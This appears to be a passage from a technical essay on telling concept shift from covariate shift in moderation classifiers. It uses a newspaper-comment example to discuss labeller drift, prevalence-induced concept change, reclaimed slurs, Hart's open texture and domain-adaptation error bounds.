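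Stability was lower between sessions that were further apart, which suggests that some participants changed how they weighed the features, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to only 60 choices will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, but this sampling error should be about as large for neighbouring sessions as for distant ones, so it doesn't explain the decline.

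The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures. The 147 people who were stable on both came to rely more on the features they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed the weights considerably from session to session. Of the rest, 49 gave stable answers while their models changed, and 55 gave unstable answers while their models stayed much the same.

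These differences affected how well a computer could predict the choices. A neural network trained on one participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict answers that vary at random. But for people unstable on both measures, models trained on a single session also did worse as more choices passed after training. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training and just missed significance for the other. Purely random variation would not produce such a trend, so these participants' standards, or at least their ways of answering, were changing.

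Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection and experience, from changes due to fatigue, lapses of attention or other morally arbitrary causes. They think an AI system should follow the legitimate changes and ignore the rest. But a person's choices often fit both descriptions. A participant who uses fewer features in later sessions may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to her. They conclude that one can't tell from choices alone why a person changed, and would also have to collect people's reasons.

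The experiment lasted a couple of weeks, a short time for moral views to develop, and its participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions. About a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and they may have been unusually conscientious. Professional moderators with a written rule could be more consistent. Still, 6–20% is large enough to hide a modest change in the norm.

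### Different labellers and different questions

Changing who does the labelling can change the recorded labels even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one group of labellers rejects 20% of jokes about religion and another group rejects 60%. If the first group supplies 90% of the labels, 24% will be rejections. If the newspaper then hires more people from the second group, so that each group supplies half the labels, 40% will be rejections.

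If a written rule defines the norm, this is a change in the labelling process, and at least one of the groups is misapplying the rule. If the newspaper wants its classifier to reflect its readers' opinions, and the hiring follows a real change in who reads it, then the norm has changed. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgements to vary across groups, cultures, places and times, and they acknowledge that their own labellers all came from one crowdsourcing site, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their results might differ with another pool.

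The main finding of that experiment was that people see fewer violations when they apply a rule directly than when they check for the features it forbids. Changing the labelling instructions can therefore change the labels. Suppose a newspaper has been asking labellers whether a comment contains obscene language, and starts asking whether the comment breaks the rule against obscene language. Its records will probably contain fewer violations from then on, as though the newspaper had relaxed its norm.

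Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the labels differed only because people who read the rule knew more about the situation. A short skirt, for example, may seem unremarkable until one learns that the question concerns a school. They told a further group the purpose of the judgement but not the rule, so people looking at clothes knew that the question was whether someone could wear them in an office or school. This group's labels still differed significantly from those of people who applied the rule. For comments, the extra context even increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

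The differences were largest on contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the people who only checked for features. Up to 63% of the contentious pictures of meals received significantly different labels under the two procedures. People are also most likely to challenge decisions about contentious items. As one interpretation, which they did not test, the researchers suggest that people who apply a rule give the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation may harm someone, whereas wrongly describing a picture harms nobody.

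Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same direction, and those trained on labels for features were stricter than people who had applied the rule. Training on answers to the wrong question reduced accuracy, on average, by as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For forum comments, switching to labels from people who had applied the rule raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model raised it by 2.1%.

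New instructions sometimes accompany a real change of norm. Meta, for example, gave its moderators new guidance because it had revised its rule. A newspaper should keep dated copies of both its rules and its instructions, so that when the labels change, it can check whether the rule changed, the wording of the question changed, or both.

### When violations become rare

In all the look-alikes described so far, covariate shift (a change in P(X)) and concept shift (a change in P(Y|X)) can each occur without the other, and the difficulty is to find out which has occurred. Levari and colleagues found a case in which a change in P(X) causes a change in P(Y|X).

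The researchers asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics committee and approve or reject 240 short proposals for scientific studies. They classified each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical based on earlier ratings by other people. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give participants a plant, describe it as a natural remedy for itching and record their reactions when it made them itch.

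For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%, or about three of the last 72. These students were more likely to reject an ambiguous proposal among the last 48 proposals than among the first 48, while the students who saw a constant mix were equally likely to reject one in both periods.

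Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. They had already found it when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple ones blue, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed. The researchers tried the warning and the payment only with dots, so a moderator with a detailed rule and some training might be able to resist the effect.

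Let M be the mix of cases that a labeller has recently seen. Her verdict depends on M as well as on the case x, so the relevant probability is P(R | x, M). Covariate shift, by definition, changes this mix from M_S to M_T. The old labels remain valid only if P(R | x, M_S) equals P(R | x, M_T), and for the ambiguous proposals it did not. The researchers changed only P(X), by varying how often each kind of proposal appeared, and this changed the recorded labelling rule.

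A newspaper could cause such a change itself. Suppose it bans its most abusive readers and crude insults fall from 10% of comments to 1%. The moderators may start to reject sarcastic comments they used to accept. A classifier trained on last year's labels will seem to have become too lenient, and an engineer may conclude that the newspaper has adopted a stricter norm. The newspaper may also underestimate how well the ban has worked, because its moderators still find plenty to reject. Levari and colleagues suggest that institutions set up to reduce a social problem can fail to notice their own success for this reason.

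We can keep the definitions by taking P(Y|X) to refer to the correct labels. On that view, the norm stayed fixed and the students made more mistakes at the end. This works for some concepts. Levari and colleagues point out that a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. But they also say that a shopper is right to consider speckled bananas ripe when there are few yellow ones. Some standards depend on what is available, and a standard of politeness might be one of them.

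If the norm is a written rule, the moderators have drifted away from it and the newspaper should correct their labels. If the norm is whatever the community currently finds unacceptable, and the whole community has drifted in the same way, the old labels are out of date. That would be a gradual change like the one in "aggression", caused by a change in P(X). The labels would be the same in both cases.

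### How well the effect holds up

Other researchers have reproduced the effect twice with colours, according to *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract. The mix of colours also changed how similar people judged them to be, even when nobody asked them to sort the colours into categories. A new test of the original paper is still open to collaborators, according to FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in a list of studies nominated for replication. The experiment with ethical proposals deserves replication more than the experiments with dots, because it is the closest to moderation.

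Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question how general the effect is. They cite experiments in which it appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, a difference that matches stereotypes in the media. If the effect were an automatic response to frequency, it should appear in both. They also discuss a leading explanation, range–frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its position among the others they have seen. When extreme cases become rare, an ambiguous one ranks higher among those that remain. A later study by Levari supports this explanation. When the rarer category was made more extreme, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. A newspaper that still receives the occasional appalling comment might therefore see less drift than one whose worst comments have become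 milder.

Feedback may matter even more, because people can become stricter or more lenient depending on whether they learn after each judgement if they were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) describes an older, well-established finding that people who search for something rare tend to miss it. A radiologist who seldom sees a tumour, for example, becomes more reluctant to report one. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) reports a large online study of skin lesions in which people who saw few diseased lesions became more reluctant to diagnose disease when they received feedback. Without feedback, they moved slightly in the direction that Levari and colleagues had found, but the change was not statistically significant.

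Both situations occur in comment moderation. A moderator who works alone gets little feedback and might become stricter as abuse becomes rarer, while one whose supervisor checks each decision might become more lenient. These experiments used medical images, and whether a lesion is diseased is a matter of fact, so the results are only suggestive about comments. They do mean that a newspaper can't assume it knows which way its moderators' judgments drift and correct for it.

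Classifiers also drift when the mix of categories changes during training. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of numbers drawn equally from two categories at first, and later about 90% from one of them. The rule that separated the categories stayed fixed. In a test with the unequal mix, the network recognised nearly every item in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues saw in people. The network was tiny and its inputs were single numbers, so a large language model might behave differently. But many models that learn by minimising their errors tend to favour the common category. If a newspaper retrains its classifier while abuse is becoming rarer, the classifier may start to miss ambiguous comments just as the moderators start to reject them. The classifier and the moderators would then disagree more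 often, even though the rule had not changed.

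## Borderline cases: missing inputs and questions the old norm never settled

In the heat pump advertisement example, the proposed law affects the correct label but doesn't appear in the input. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call a fact like this a *hidden context*. They point out that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa.

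Their practical example is a program that moved work between the computers in a cluster. It had to recognise overloaded machines, but its only inputs were the lengths of the processor and disk queues. Whether a queue of a given length meant overload depended on the mix of jobs, so when the mix changed, the same queue lengths could need a different label. An engineer who also recorded the mix of jobs might have found that the rule for recognising overload had never changed.

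### The redescription argument

The example suggests a general argument that concept shift is only covariate shift with something left out:

1. The correct label of a case depends on facts. If two cases deserve different labels, they differ in some fact, which may concern the speaker, the place, the date or the norm in force.
2. In principle, one could put all of these facts into the input.
3. Nothing would then remain that could make the same input deserve different labels in source and target, so P(Y|X) would be fixed.
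4. Any difference between source and target would therefore be a difference in P(X), which is covariate shift.

If z stands for the hidden facts, the labelling rule for the visible input x is an average over them:

P(Y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(Y | x, z), summed over all z

On this argument, P(Y | x, z) is the same in source and target, so if P(Y | x) has changed, P(z | x) must have changed too. That means the same visible input now tends to come with different hidden facts.

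*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives an example in which the shift between source and target is a covariate shift, but stops being one when some components of the input are dropped. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that adding a component can make the shift a covariate shift again. Suppose the newspaper's software passes each comment to the classifier with the thread it belongs to, but sometimes fails and leaves the thread field empty. An empty field then means either that the comment began a thread or that the software failed. If failures become more common, the mix of correct labels among comments with an empty field may change, as though the norm had changed. Adding a flag that marks the failures separates the two cases.

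The proof assumes that the failures are random or depend only on things the input always includes, such as comment length. If the software fails mostly on long, angry threads and later starts to fail on short, friendly ones, comments with the flag will deserve different labels than before. The newspaper would then need to add another column to the input.

### Adding the norm to the input

The argument holds, at least if its first premise is true. But it doesn't follow that methods for covariate shift can handle a changed norm, because the new norm is an input value that never appears in the source data. The second scenario of the running example shows this problem once the data include a column for the norm's version.

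| Type of comment | Norm version | Share of source | Share of target | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| B | old | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| C | old | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| A | new | 0% | 60% | undefined |
| B | new | 0% | 30% | undefined |
| C | new | 0% | 10% | undefined |

With this column, P(Y|X) is the same in source and target. A type B comment is acceptable under the old norm and unacceptable under the new one, regardless of when someone judges it. But every source comment has a weight of 0, so the weighted error is 0%, while the true target error is 33%. The only warning is that the weights average 0 when they should average 1.

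The column doesn't even show that the labels for types A and C are still good. Someone who reads the newspaper's announcement knows that they are, because it mentions only mockery of politicians, but that knowledge comes from the announcement. (A column with the full text of the rule would contain more information than a version number, which is the idea behind classifiers that read the rule.)

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* describes the same situation in general terms. Even if a single function gives the correct label in both source and target, nobody can learn all of it from a source that never produces the target's inputs.

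The extra column does help if the source contains the relevant value. Suppose the newspaper bans mockery of politicians only during election campaigns, and a fifth of the source comments, with the usual mix of types, come from past campaigns. In the next campaign, every comment will fall under the ban. Source comments from past campaigns therefore get a weight of 1/0.20 = 5 and all others get 0. If the classifier is the same as before, its weighted error is

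0.12 × 5 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 5 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 5 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.33

This figure is correct, and the newspaper can calculate it before the campaign begins. Widmer and Kubat also use recurring contexts, such as the seasons in weather forecasting. One of their programs stores its old descriptions of a concept and tries them again when it detects a change.

They acknowledge that no program can keep up with unrestricted change. In their extreme example, the correct label for every input switches at random between 0 and 1 after each case. By the redescription argument, this too is a covariate shift, with a coin toss as the missing input, but nobody can know the result of the toss in advance. González and colleagues likewise write that changes in a concept are external to the learning procedure, and that no method is robust to arbitrary changes. The redescription helps only if one can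 record the missing fact and has source labels for the value it will take.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have adopted slurs that others used against them, and use the words among themselves with affection or pride. When the correct label for a post containing such a word changes, the cause may be a change in the speaker, the meaning or the norm.

Meta already allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, provided their intent is clear, according to the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, looked at five posts that Meta had removed. In one, a guest on a Greek podcast used a slur for gay men to describe their own walk and way of dressing. In another, a user in Ecuador greeted a friend with a word that people have used to demean indigenous and mestizo people. In its own *Slurs in Positive Context*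 (2026), Meta acknowledges that all five removals were errors. The norm did not change in these cases. The posts were acceptable because of who was speaking, what they intended or how people use the word locally, which the words alone often don't reveal.

Suppose a wording is acceptable under the rule if the author is gay and unacceptable otherwise. If gay people wrote 20% of the posts with this wording in the source data and 70% in the target data, P(acceptable | text) rises from 0.2 to 0.7. A classifier that receives only the text should therefore change its label to "acceptable", even though the norm is the same. One that also receives the author's identity should keep its old verdicts.

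In practice, knowing the author's identity settles less than this. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted group said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For two of the slurs, they tended to want fewer posts reported if the author belonged to the group. But they often disagreed with one another under both assumptions. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.18 for authors inside the group and 0.15 for authors outside it.

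The researchers recruited a small sample through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures mean little. Still, disagreement this strong suggests either that further facts are missing or that members of the same group apply different norms. Interviews with seven of the annotators pointed to differences in personal history. One could follow the redescription argument and add the annotator's history to the input too, but this would describe the annotator instead of the post, and somebody would have to decide whose history the classifier should use.

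A classifier that never receives the author's identity can still match people's judgments better under one assumption about the author than under another. Chance and colleagues compared their annotators' judgments with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used tool that rates text for abuse. For the slur against Black people, the tool's scores were closer to the share of annotators who wanted a post reported when the author was supposedly not Black (an average difference of 0.14) than when the author was supposedly Black (0.42).

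Predicting the missing fact may not help much. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether an author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community and combined it with a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combined model did about as well as a strong text-based model. Spelling out the distinction may not help either. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found that definitions of reclaimed use changed models' explanations more than their decisions. A newspaper might also have good reasons not to record its readers' ethnicity or sexuality.

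Philosophers disagree about what changes when a group reclaims a word. Jusińska's *Slur Reclamation* (2021) compares two accounts. On the first, the word acquires a second meaning, so the missing fact is which meaning the speaker intends. On the second, the speaker echoes the insult to reject it, so the missing fact is the speaker's attitude. Jusińska combines the two, arguing from the history of "queer" and of the slur against Black people that the meaning changes and that echoing helps explain how. If the source data predate the new meaning, that meaning is outside the source's support, even if the ban on insults has not changed.

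In *Inflammatory Language*, Lepore rejects a third view, that slurs offend because they are taboo. If that view were right, a group that reclaims a slur would be partly lifting a prohibition, which would change the norm itself.

One of Meta's decisions is harder to classify. According to the Oversight Board's *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech*, someone posted a comment that mocked a Kenyan politician's supporters with the word "tugeges". Meta's automated system removed the comment because Meta listed the word as a slur. Meta took the word off the list in June 2025, when the Board asked about it, and later restored the comment. If the list is the norm, this is concept shift, because the same comment deserved removal in May but not in July.

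But Meta also has a definition of slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people with a protected characteristic. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concludes that the word should not have counted as a slur when the comment was posted. On this view, the norm is the definition, which never changed, so the removal was a false positive. Either way, the classifier should accept such comments from now on. The two views differ on whether the archived removals were right at the time.

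### Contemporary community standards

A rule can also require people to apply whatever standard their community holds. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court set out a three-part test for obscenity. The first part is whether "the average person, applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The second is whether it shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way. The third is whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

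No court or legislature has revised the obscenity test since 1973, but a jury today would probably acquit sellers of some material that a jury then would have found obscene. A classifier trained on verdicts from the 1970s would therefore be too strict today.

The test depends on place as well as time. The Court wrote that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. Place is a hidden context, but trial records include it, so an engineer can add a column for it. The column will help wherever the source data include enough verdicts from that place. The records also include the date, but the source data contain no verdicts from future years. An engineer can extrapolate a trend in the verdicts only by assuming that it will continue.

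Whether the norm has changed depends on what counts as the norm. The obscenity test's instruction to apply the community's standard is the same as in 1973, so one could say that the norm is fixed and only a fact about the community has changed. But if a norm is whatever determines which cases count as acceptable at a given time and place, the community's standard is part of the norm, and the norm has changed. The heat pump advertisement is a different kind of case. Facebook's rule also refers to something outside itself, but it refers to proposed laws, which are ordinary facts that anyone can look up, rather than to a standard of acceptability.

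The third part of the test does not change in this way. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that it depends not on community standards but on whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. An old finding that a novel has literary value may therefore still be good when an old finding about prurient interest is out of date. A newspaper that bans whatever its average reader finds insulting could use the same distinction. If its moderators record separately whether a comment mentions a politician, whether it contains mockery and whether the average reader would feel insulted, only the answers to the last question go out of date as readers change their minds.

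### Comments that nobody has judged

Suppose readers begin to send comments that a chatbot wrote for them (type D). These make up 20% of the target and none of the source, while the other 80% of the target has the old mix of types A, B and C under the old norm. The classifier is wrong on 9% of the comments in that old mix, which contributes 0.80 × 0.09 = 7.2 percentage points to its target error. Type D contributes between 0 and 20 points, so the target error is between 7.2% and 27.2%, and more source labels would not narrow this range.

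*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the difficulty is more than a shortage of labels, because P_S(unacceptable | x) is undefined for an input x that never occurs in the source. It is the probability of drawing x with the label "unacceptable", divided by the probability of drawing x, which gives 0/0 for such an input.

The general definition, which also covers continuous inputs, avoids the division. It accepts any function as the source's labelling rule if, for every region B of inputs,

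P_S(Y = unacceptable and X in B) = ∫_B P_S(unacceptable | x) dP_S(x)

The equation requires the function to give the right total of unacceptable comments in each region. If the source has no comments in a region Z, both sides are 0 there whatever values the function takes. Its values on Z can therefore be any numbers between 0 and 1, and it will still be a correct labelling rule for the source.

By Lemma 2.2 of the paper, if the target's support includes inputs outside the source's support, the average of the source's labelling rule over the target is arbitrary. An earlier version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), shows why by splitting this average into two integrals. The source determines the first, which covers the inputs outside Z. The second covers Z, and its value depends entirely on the numbers somebody chose to fill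 in. In the example, types A, B and C belong to the first integral and type D to the second.

This affects the definition of covariate shift, which requires that P_S(Y | x) = P_T(Y | x). Suppose the newspaper's editors now reject every comment of type D. One editor says that the norm always excluded such comments, and sets P_S(unacceptable | x) to 1 for them. Another says that the norm has just changed, and sets it to 0. Both functions agree with every source label that exists or could exist. For type D, then, the statement that the norm stayed the same has no content in the data. (Chen and Xia's own measure compares each target input mainly with nearby source inputs, which makes it possible to estimate, but a nearby comment may deserve a different label.)

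Their result is about what the data determine, but a norm can cover cases that the data don't. When people invented the word "caravandals", for example, Facebook's reviewers could apply the existing rule to it without deciding anything new.

### Open texture

Other new cases do require a decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a 1958 article and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart held that every general term has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature of rules he called *open texture*. In his view, the rule's writers had not settled the doubtful cases, partly because they could not foresee them all and partly because they had not yet decided what they wanted in them.

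Open texture is different from a lack of data. People may have cycled through the park every day for years, with some wardens stopping them and others waving them through. Bicycles would be well inside the support of the wardens' records, but the records would show only that the wardens disagree. A new model of sports car has never been in the park, yet no one doubts that the rule excludes it.

If Hart is right, the redescription argument falsely assumes that the facts always determine the correct label. If the rule has no answer about bicycles until the council decides, a complete list of the facts before the decision doesn't determine a label. A defender of the argument can add the council's later decision to the input, but then the input contains the answer, and it is trivial that the same input always gets the same label.

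### Whether a rule's purpose settles new cases

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart in 1958 that people interpret a rule by asking what it is for. He imagined patriots who want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. If Fuller is right, even cases that seem clear depend on the rule's purpose, which may also settle new cases.

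A rule's purpose often settles whether it covers a new case. If a ban on vehicles in a park exists to keep the park quiet and safe, it excludes a noisy new kind of motorbike and admits a slow electric wheelchair. But an electric scooter is both quiet and fast, so the aim of quiet favours admitting it while the aim of safety favours keeping it out. The council could have said in advance which mattered more, but probably didn't. Hart made a similar point about a toy car. He argued that the rule's aim is indeterminate until somebody asks how much peace the park should give up for the children's enjoyment, and that answering the question makes the aim more definite.

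Meta's definition of a slur includes a reason for the ban, so it is a real test of Fuller's view. In the Kenyan case, the Board could use that reason to argue that "tugeges" did not belong on the list, and Meta removed it. This supports Fuller, since a bare list would have given the Board nothing to argue from. But Meta had the same definition when it put the word on the list, so even with a stated reason, someone still had to judge how the word works in Kenyan politics.

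A written purpose could help the newspaper decide whether to reject polite comments by chatbots, which its labels can't do. Suppose the moderators have always rejected abusive comments and accepted polite ones. They may have done so to keep the discussion civil, or to let readers hear one another's views in a civil way. Only the second purpose gives a reason to reject a polite comment by a chatbot. Since people wrote all the source comments, both purposes fit every label equally well. A classifier will probably accept the chatbots' polite comments because they resemble polite comments by people, but that resemblance is no evidence about which purpose the newspaper had.

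If the newspaper had written down the norm's purpose and that purpose clearly applies to type D, its moderators can label type D under the existing norm, as Facebook's reviewers could with "caravandals". Otherwise an editor has to decide what the norm will be for chatbot comments before anyone can label them correctly. That decision extends the norm without reversing any earlier verdict, so the newspaper can keep its whole archive and add the new labels.

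## Why importance weighting and adaptation bounds need a fixed norm

If the norm has changed, replacing P_T with P_S in the derivation of the importance weights introduces an error, and a little algebra shows how large it is. Adding P_S(Y ≠ f(x) | x) inside the target error and subtracting it again gives

error_T(f) = Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · P_S(Y ≠ f(x) | x) + Σ p_T(x) · [P_T(Y ≠ f(x) | x) − P_S(Y ≠ f(x) | x)]

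This identity holds whether or not the norm has changed, provided that every target input can also occur in the source. The sum containing w(x) is the weighted source error. The sum containing the square brackets, which we call the *relabelling term*, is how much the new labels change the classifier's chance of being wrong, averaged over target comments. The relabelling term is zero when the norm is fixed.

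The newspaper can calculate the weighted source error from its old labels and unlabelled new comments, but not the relabelling term, because P_T(Y | x) describes labels under the new norm and the newspaper has none of those labels.

Suppose the new controversy in the running example breaks out in the same week as the ban on mocking politicians. The weighted source error is 0.19, as before. The ban raises the classifier's error on type B from 10% to 90%, and type B makes up 30% of the target, so the true error is

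0.19 + 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43

When only the norm changes, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 9%, while the true error is 33%. In either case, a larger archive would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Weighted training has the same fault, because it reduces the weighted source error and leaves out the relabelling term. Suppose an engineer improves the classifier until it no longer flags any type B comments. The weighted estimate falls from 19% to 16%, but the true error rises from 43% to 46%, because type B comments should be flagged under the ban and the classifier now misses all of them.

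An editor who knows exactly what the ban covers can work out the relabelling term without new labels, by counting the type B comments that the classifier allows and those it flags. But this relies on the editor's knowledge of the new norm, which doesn't come from the comments.

### An upper limit on the target error

Importance weighting produces an estimate. Another branch of the theory tries to guarantee that the target error stays below some limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. Let H be the set of classifiers that the engineers are willing to consider. For every classifier h in H,

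error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ*

The source error, error_S(h), is 9% in the running example.

The *divergence*, d_HΔH(S, T), measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source comments and some fraction of target comments. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs. If H contains every possible classifier, then for any set of comments, some pair disagrees on exactly that set. The largest gap comes from a pair that disagrees on exactly the type A comments, which fall from 60% of source comments to 20% of target comments, so half the divergence is 0.4.

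The newspaper can get the same figure, without any verdicts on the comments, from the discriminator it trained to estimate the weights. In a pool of 100 source and 100 target comments, the best discriminator assigns type A to the source and type C to the target, and does no better than chance on type B. It misplaces 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 of the 200 comments, or 30%, so half the divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.4.

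The *joint error*, λ*, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. Under the fixed norm, one classifier can be right about every comment in both periods, so λ* is 0. After the ban, any label a classifier gives a type B comment is wrong under either the old norm or the new one. Type B makes up 30% of both mixes, so λ* is 0.3, and a larger or more flexible model would not reduce it.

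| What changes | Weighted estimate | True target error | Half the divergence | λ* | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of comments | 19% | 19% | 0.4 | 0 | 49% |
| Only the norm | 9% | 33% | 0 | 0.3 | 39% |
| Both | 19% | 43% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 79% |

The true error is below the limit in every row, including those where the norm changes. The proof shows why. Let h* be the classifier that reaches the joint error, and let error(h, h*) be how often h and h* disagree.

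1. If h is wrong about a target comment, then either h* is wrong about it too or h disagrees with h*. So error_T(h) ≤ error_T(h*) + error_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, error_T(h, h*) ≤ error_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree about a source comment, one of them is wrong. So error_S(h, h*) ≤ error_S(h) + error_S(h*).

Combining the three inequalities gives the bound, with λ* = error_S(h*) + error_T(h*). Step 2 compares classifiers only with each other, so it doesn't involve labels. The new norm enters only through error_T(h*), so changing the norm increases λ*, but the inequality still holds.

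This makes the bound correct but hard to use. Nobody can work out error_T(h*) without target labels, so the newspaper can measure only the source error and the divergence. If only the norm has changed and the newspaper assumes that λ* is small, it will conclude that the error is at most 9%, when it is 33%. Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of learning bounds in their survey and mark 16 as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

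Even the divergence is harder to estimate than the example suggests. With real comments, a discriminator with no limits on its complexity could make any two periods look completely different. Ben-David and colleagues therefore require H to have a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide points in a plane, this is 3. If d is the VC dimension and the newspaper has m unlabelled comments from each period, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ once one adds

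4 · √[(2d · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.57 to the limit for 10,000 comments from each period and 0.07 for a million from each. Modern neural networks usually have a far higher VC dimension than 10, so the formula is more useful for understanding what a guarantee depends on than for calculating one.

### When it is reasonable to assume a small joint error

An earlier version of the bound appears in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which assumes a single labelling rule for both source and target. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on several people's email and used by somebody else, on the assumption that people generally agree about what spam is. The 2010 paper drops the assumption of an identical rule but still requires one classifier that works well on both source and target, and it treats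 the difference between the two labelling rules as likely to be small.

This is plausible for the task in the earlier paper's experiments, where a program learned to identify parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and was tested on biomedical abstracts. A noun in a newspaper is still a noun in a medical abstract, so the labelling rule is nearly the same and λ* should be small for a good set of classifiers. With the original features, the program fitted its training data almost perfectly but mislabelled 25.3% of the words in the abstracts. The two kinds of text were easy to tell apart using these features, with a divergence of about 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. Random combinations of the features reduced the divergence to about 0.2 but lost information about grammar, and the error rose to 56.1%. Features chosen to behave similarly in both kinds of text kept both the training loss and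 the divergence low, and the error was 21.6%.

The bound is useful here because the researchers could measure the source error and the divergence, and had good reason to think that the joint error was small. A newspaper that wants to know whether its norm has changed can't assume that the joint error is small, because that is part of what it is trying to find out.

### A bound that names the change in labels

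λ* combines two different problems, a change in the labels and a set of classifiers that is too simple for the task. The very simple classifier that has to treat an ambiguous slang word the same way everywhere shows the second problem. Even if it is right about everything else, flagging the word where it is harmless gives a joint error of 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, although the norm is fixed.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that separates the two. If f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities that x is unacceptable under the source's rule and the target's, then

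error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{ average of |f_S − f_T| over the source, average of |f_S − f_T| over the target }

Here d(S, T) is a divergence similar to the one in the other bound, but without the factor of one half. The last term, the *labelling difference*, is zero under covariate shift, however simple the classifiers are. In the running example, the divergence is again 0.4 if H contains every classifier. The ban raises the labelling difference from 0 to 0.3, so the limits are again 49% and 79%.

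Zhao and colleagues point out that the source average of |f_S − f_T| is the error the new rule would make on the old data. To estimate it, the newspaper could ask a moderator to apply the new norm to a sample of old comments and count how many of her verdicts differ from the recorded ones. That would work well, but the newspaper would have to collect labels under the new norm, which it hoped to avoid.

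The labelling difference and λ* can both understate how much a new norm affects the target. Suppose the newspaper reverses the labels on type C instead of type B. This changes the labels of 50% of target comments but only 10% of source comments. The labelling difference is the smaller of these figures, 0.1, and λ* is also 0.1. The classifier's true error becomes 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.39. This is still below the limit, 0.09 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.59, because the divergence already allows for the growth in type C.

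### Aligning the features of old and new data

Since engineers can measure the divergence, many methods try to reduce it. A neural network learns features that a discriminator can't use to separate source from target, while a classifier learns from those features and the source labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that people use these methods when they assume the labelling function is fixed.

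Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which such a method makes matters worse. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 if the number is above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 if the number is below 3/2. A classifier that assigns 1 to numbers between −½ and 3/2, and 0 to all others, labels every source and target input correctly, so λ* is 0.

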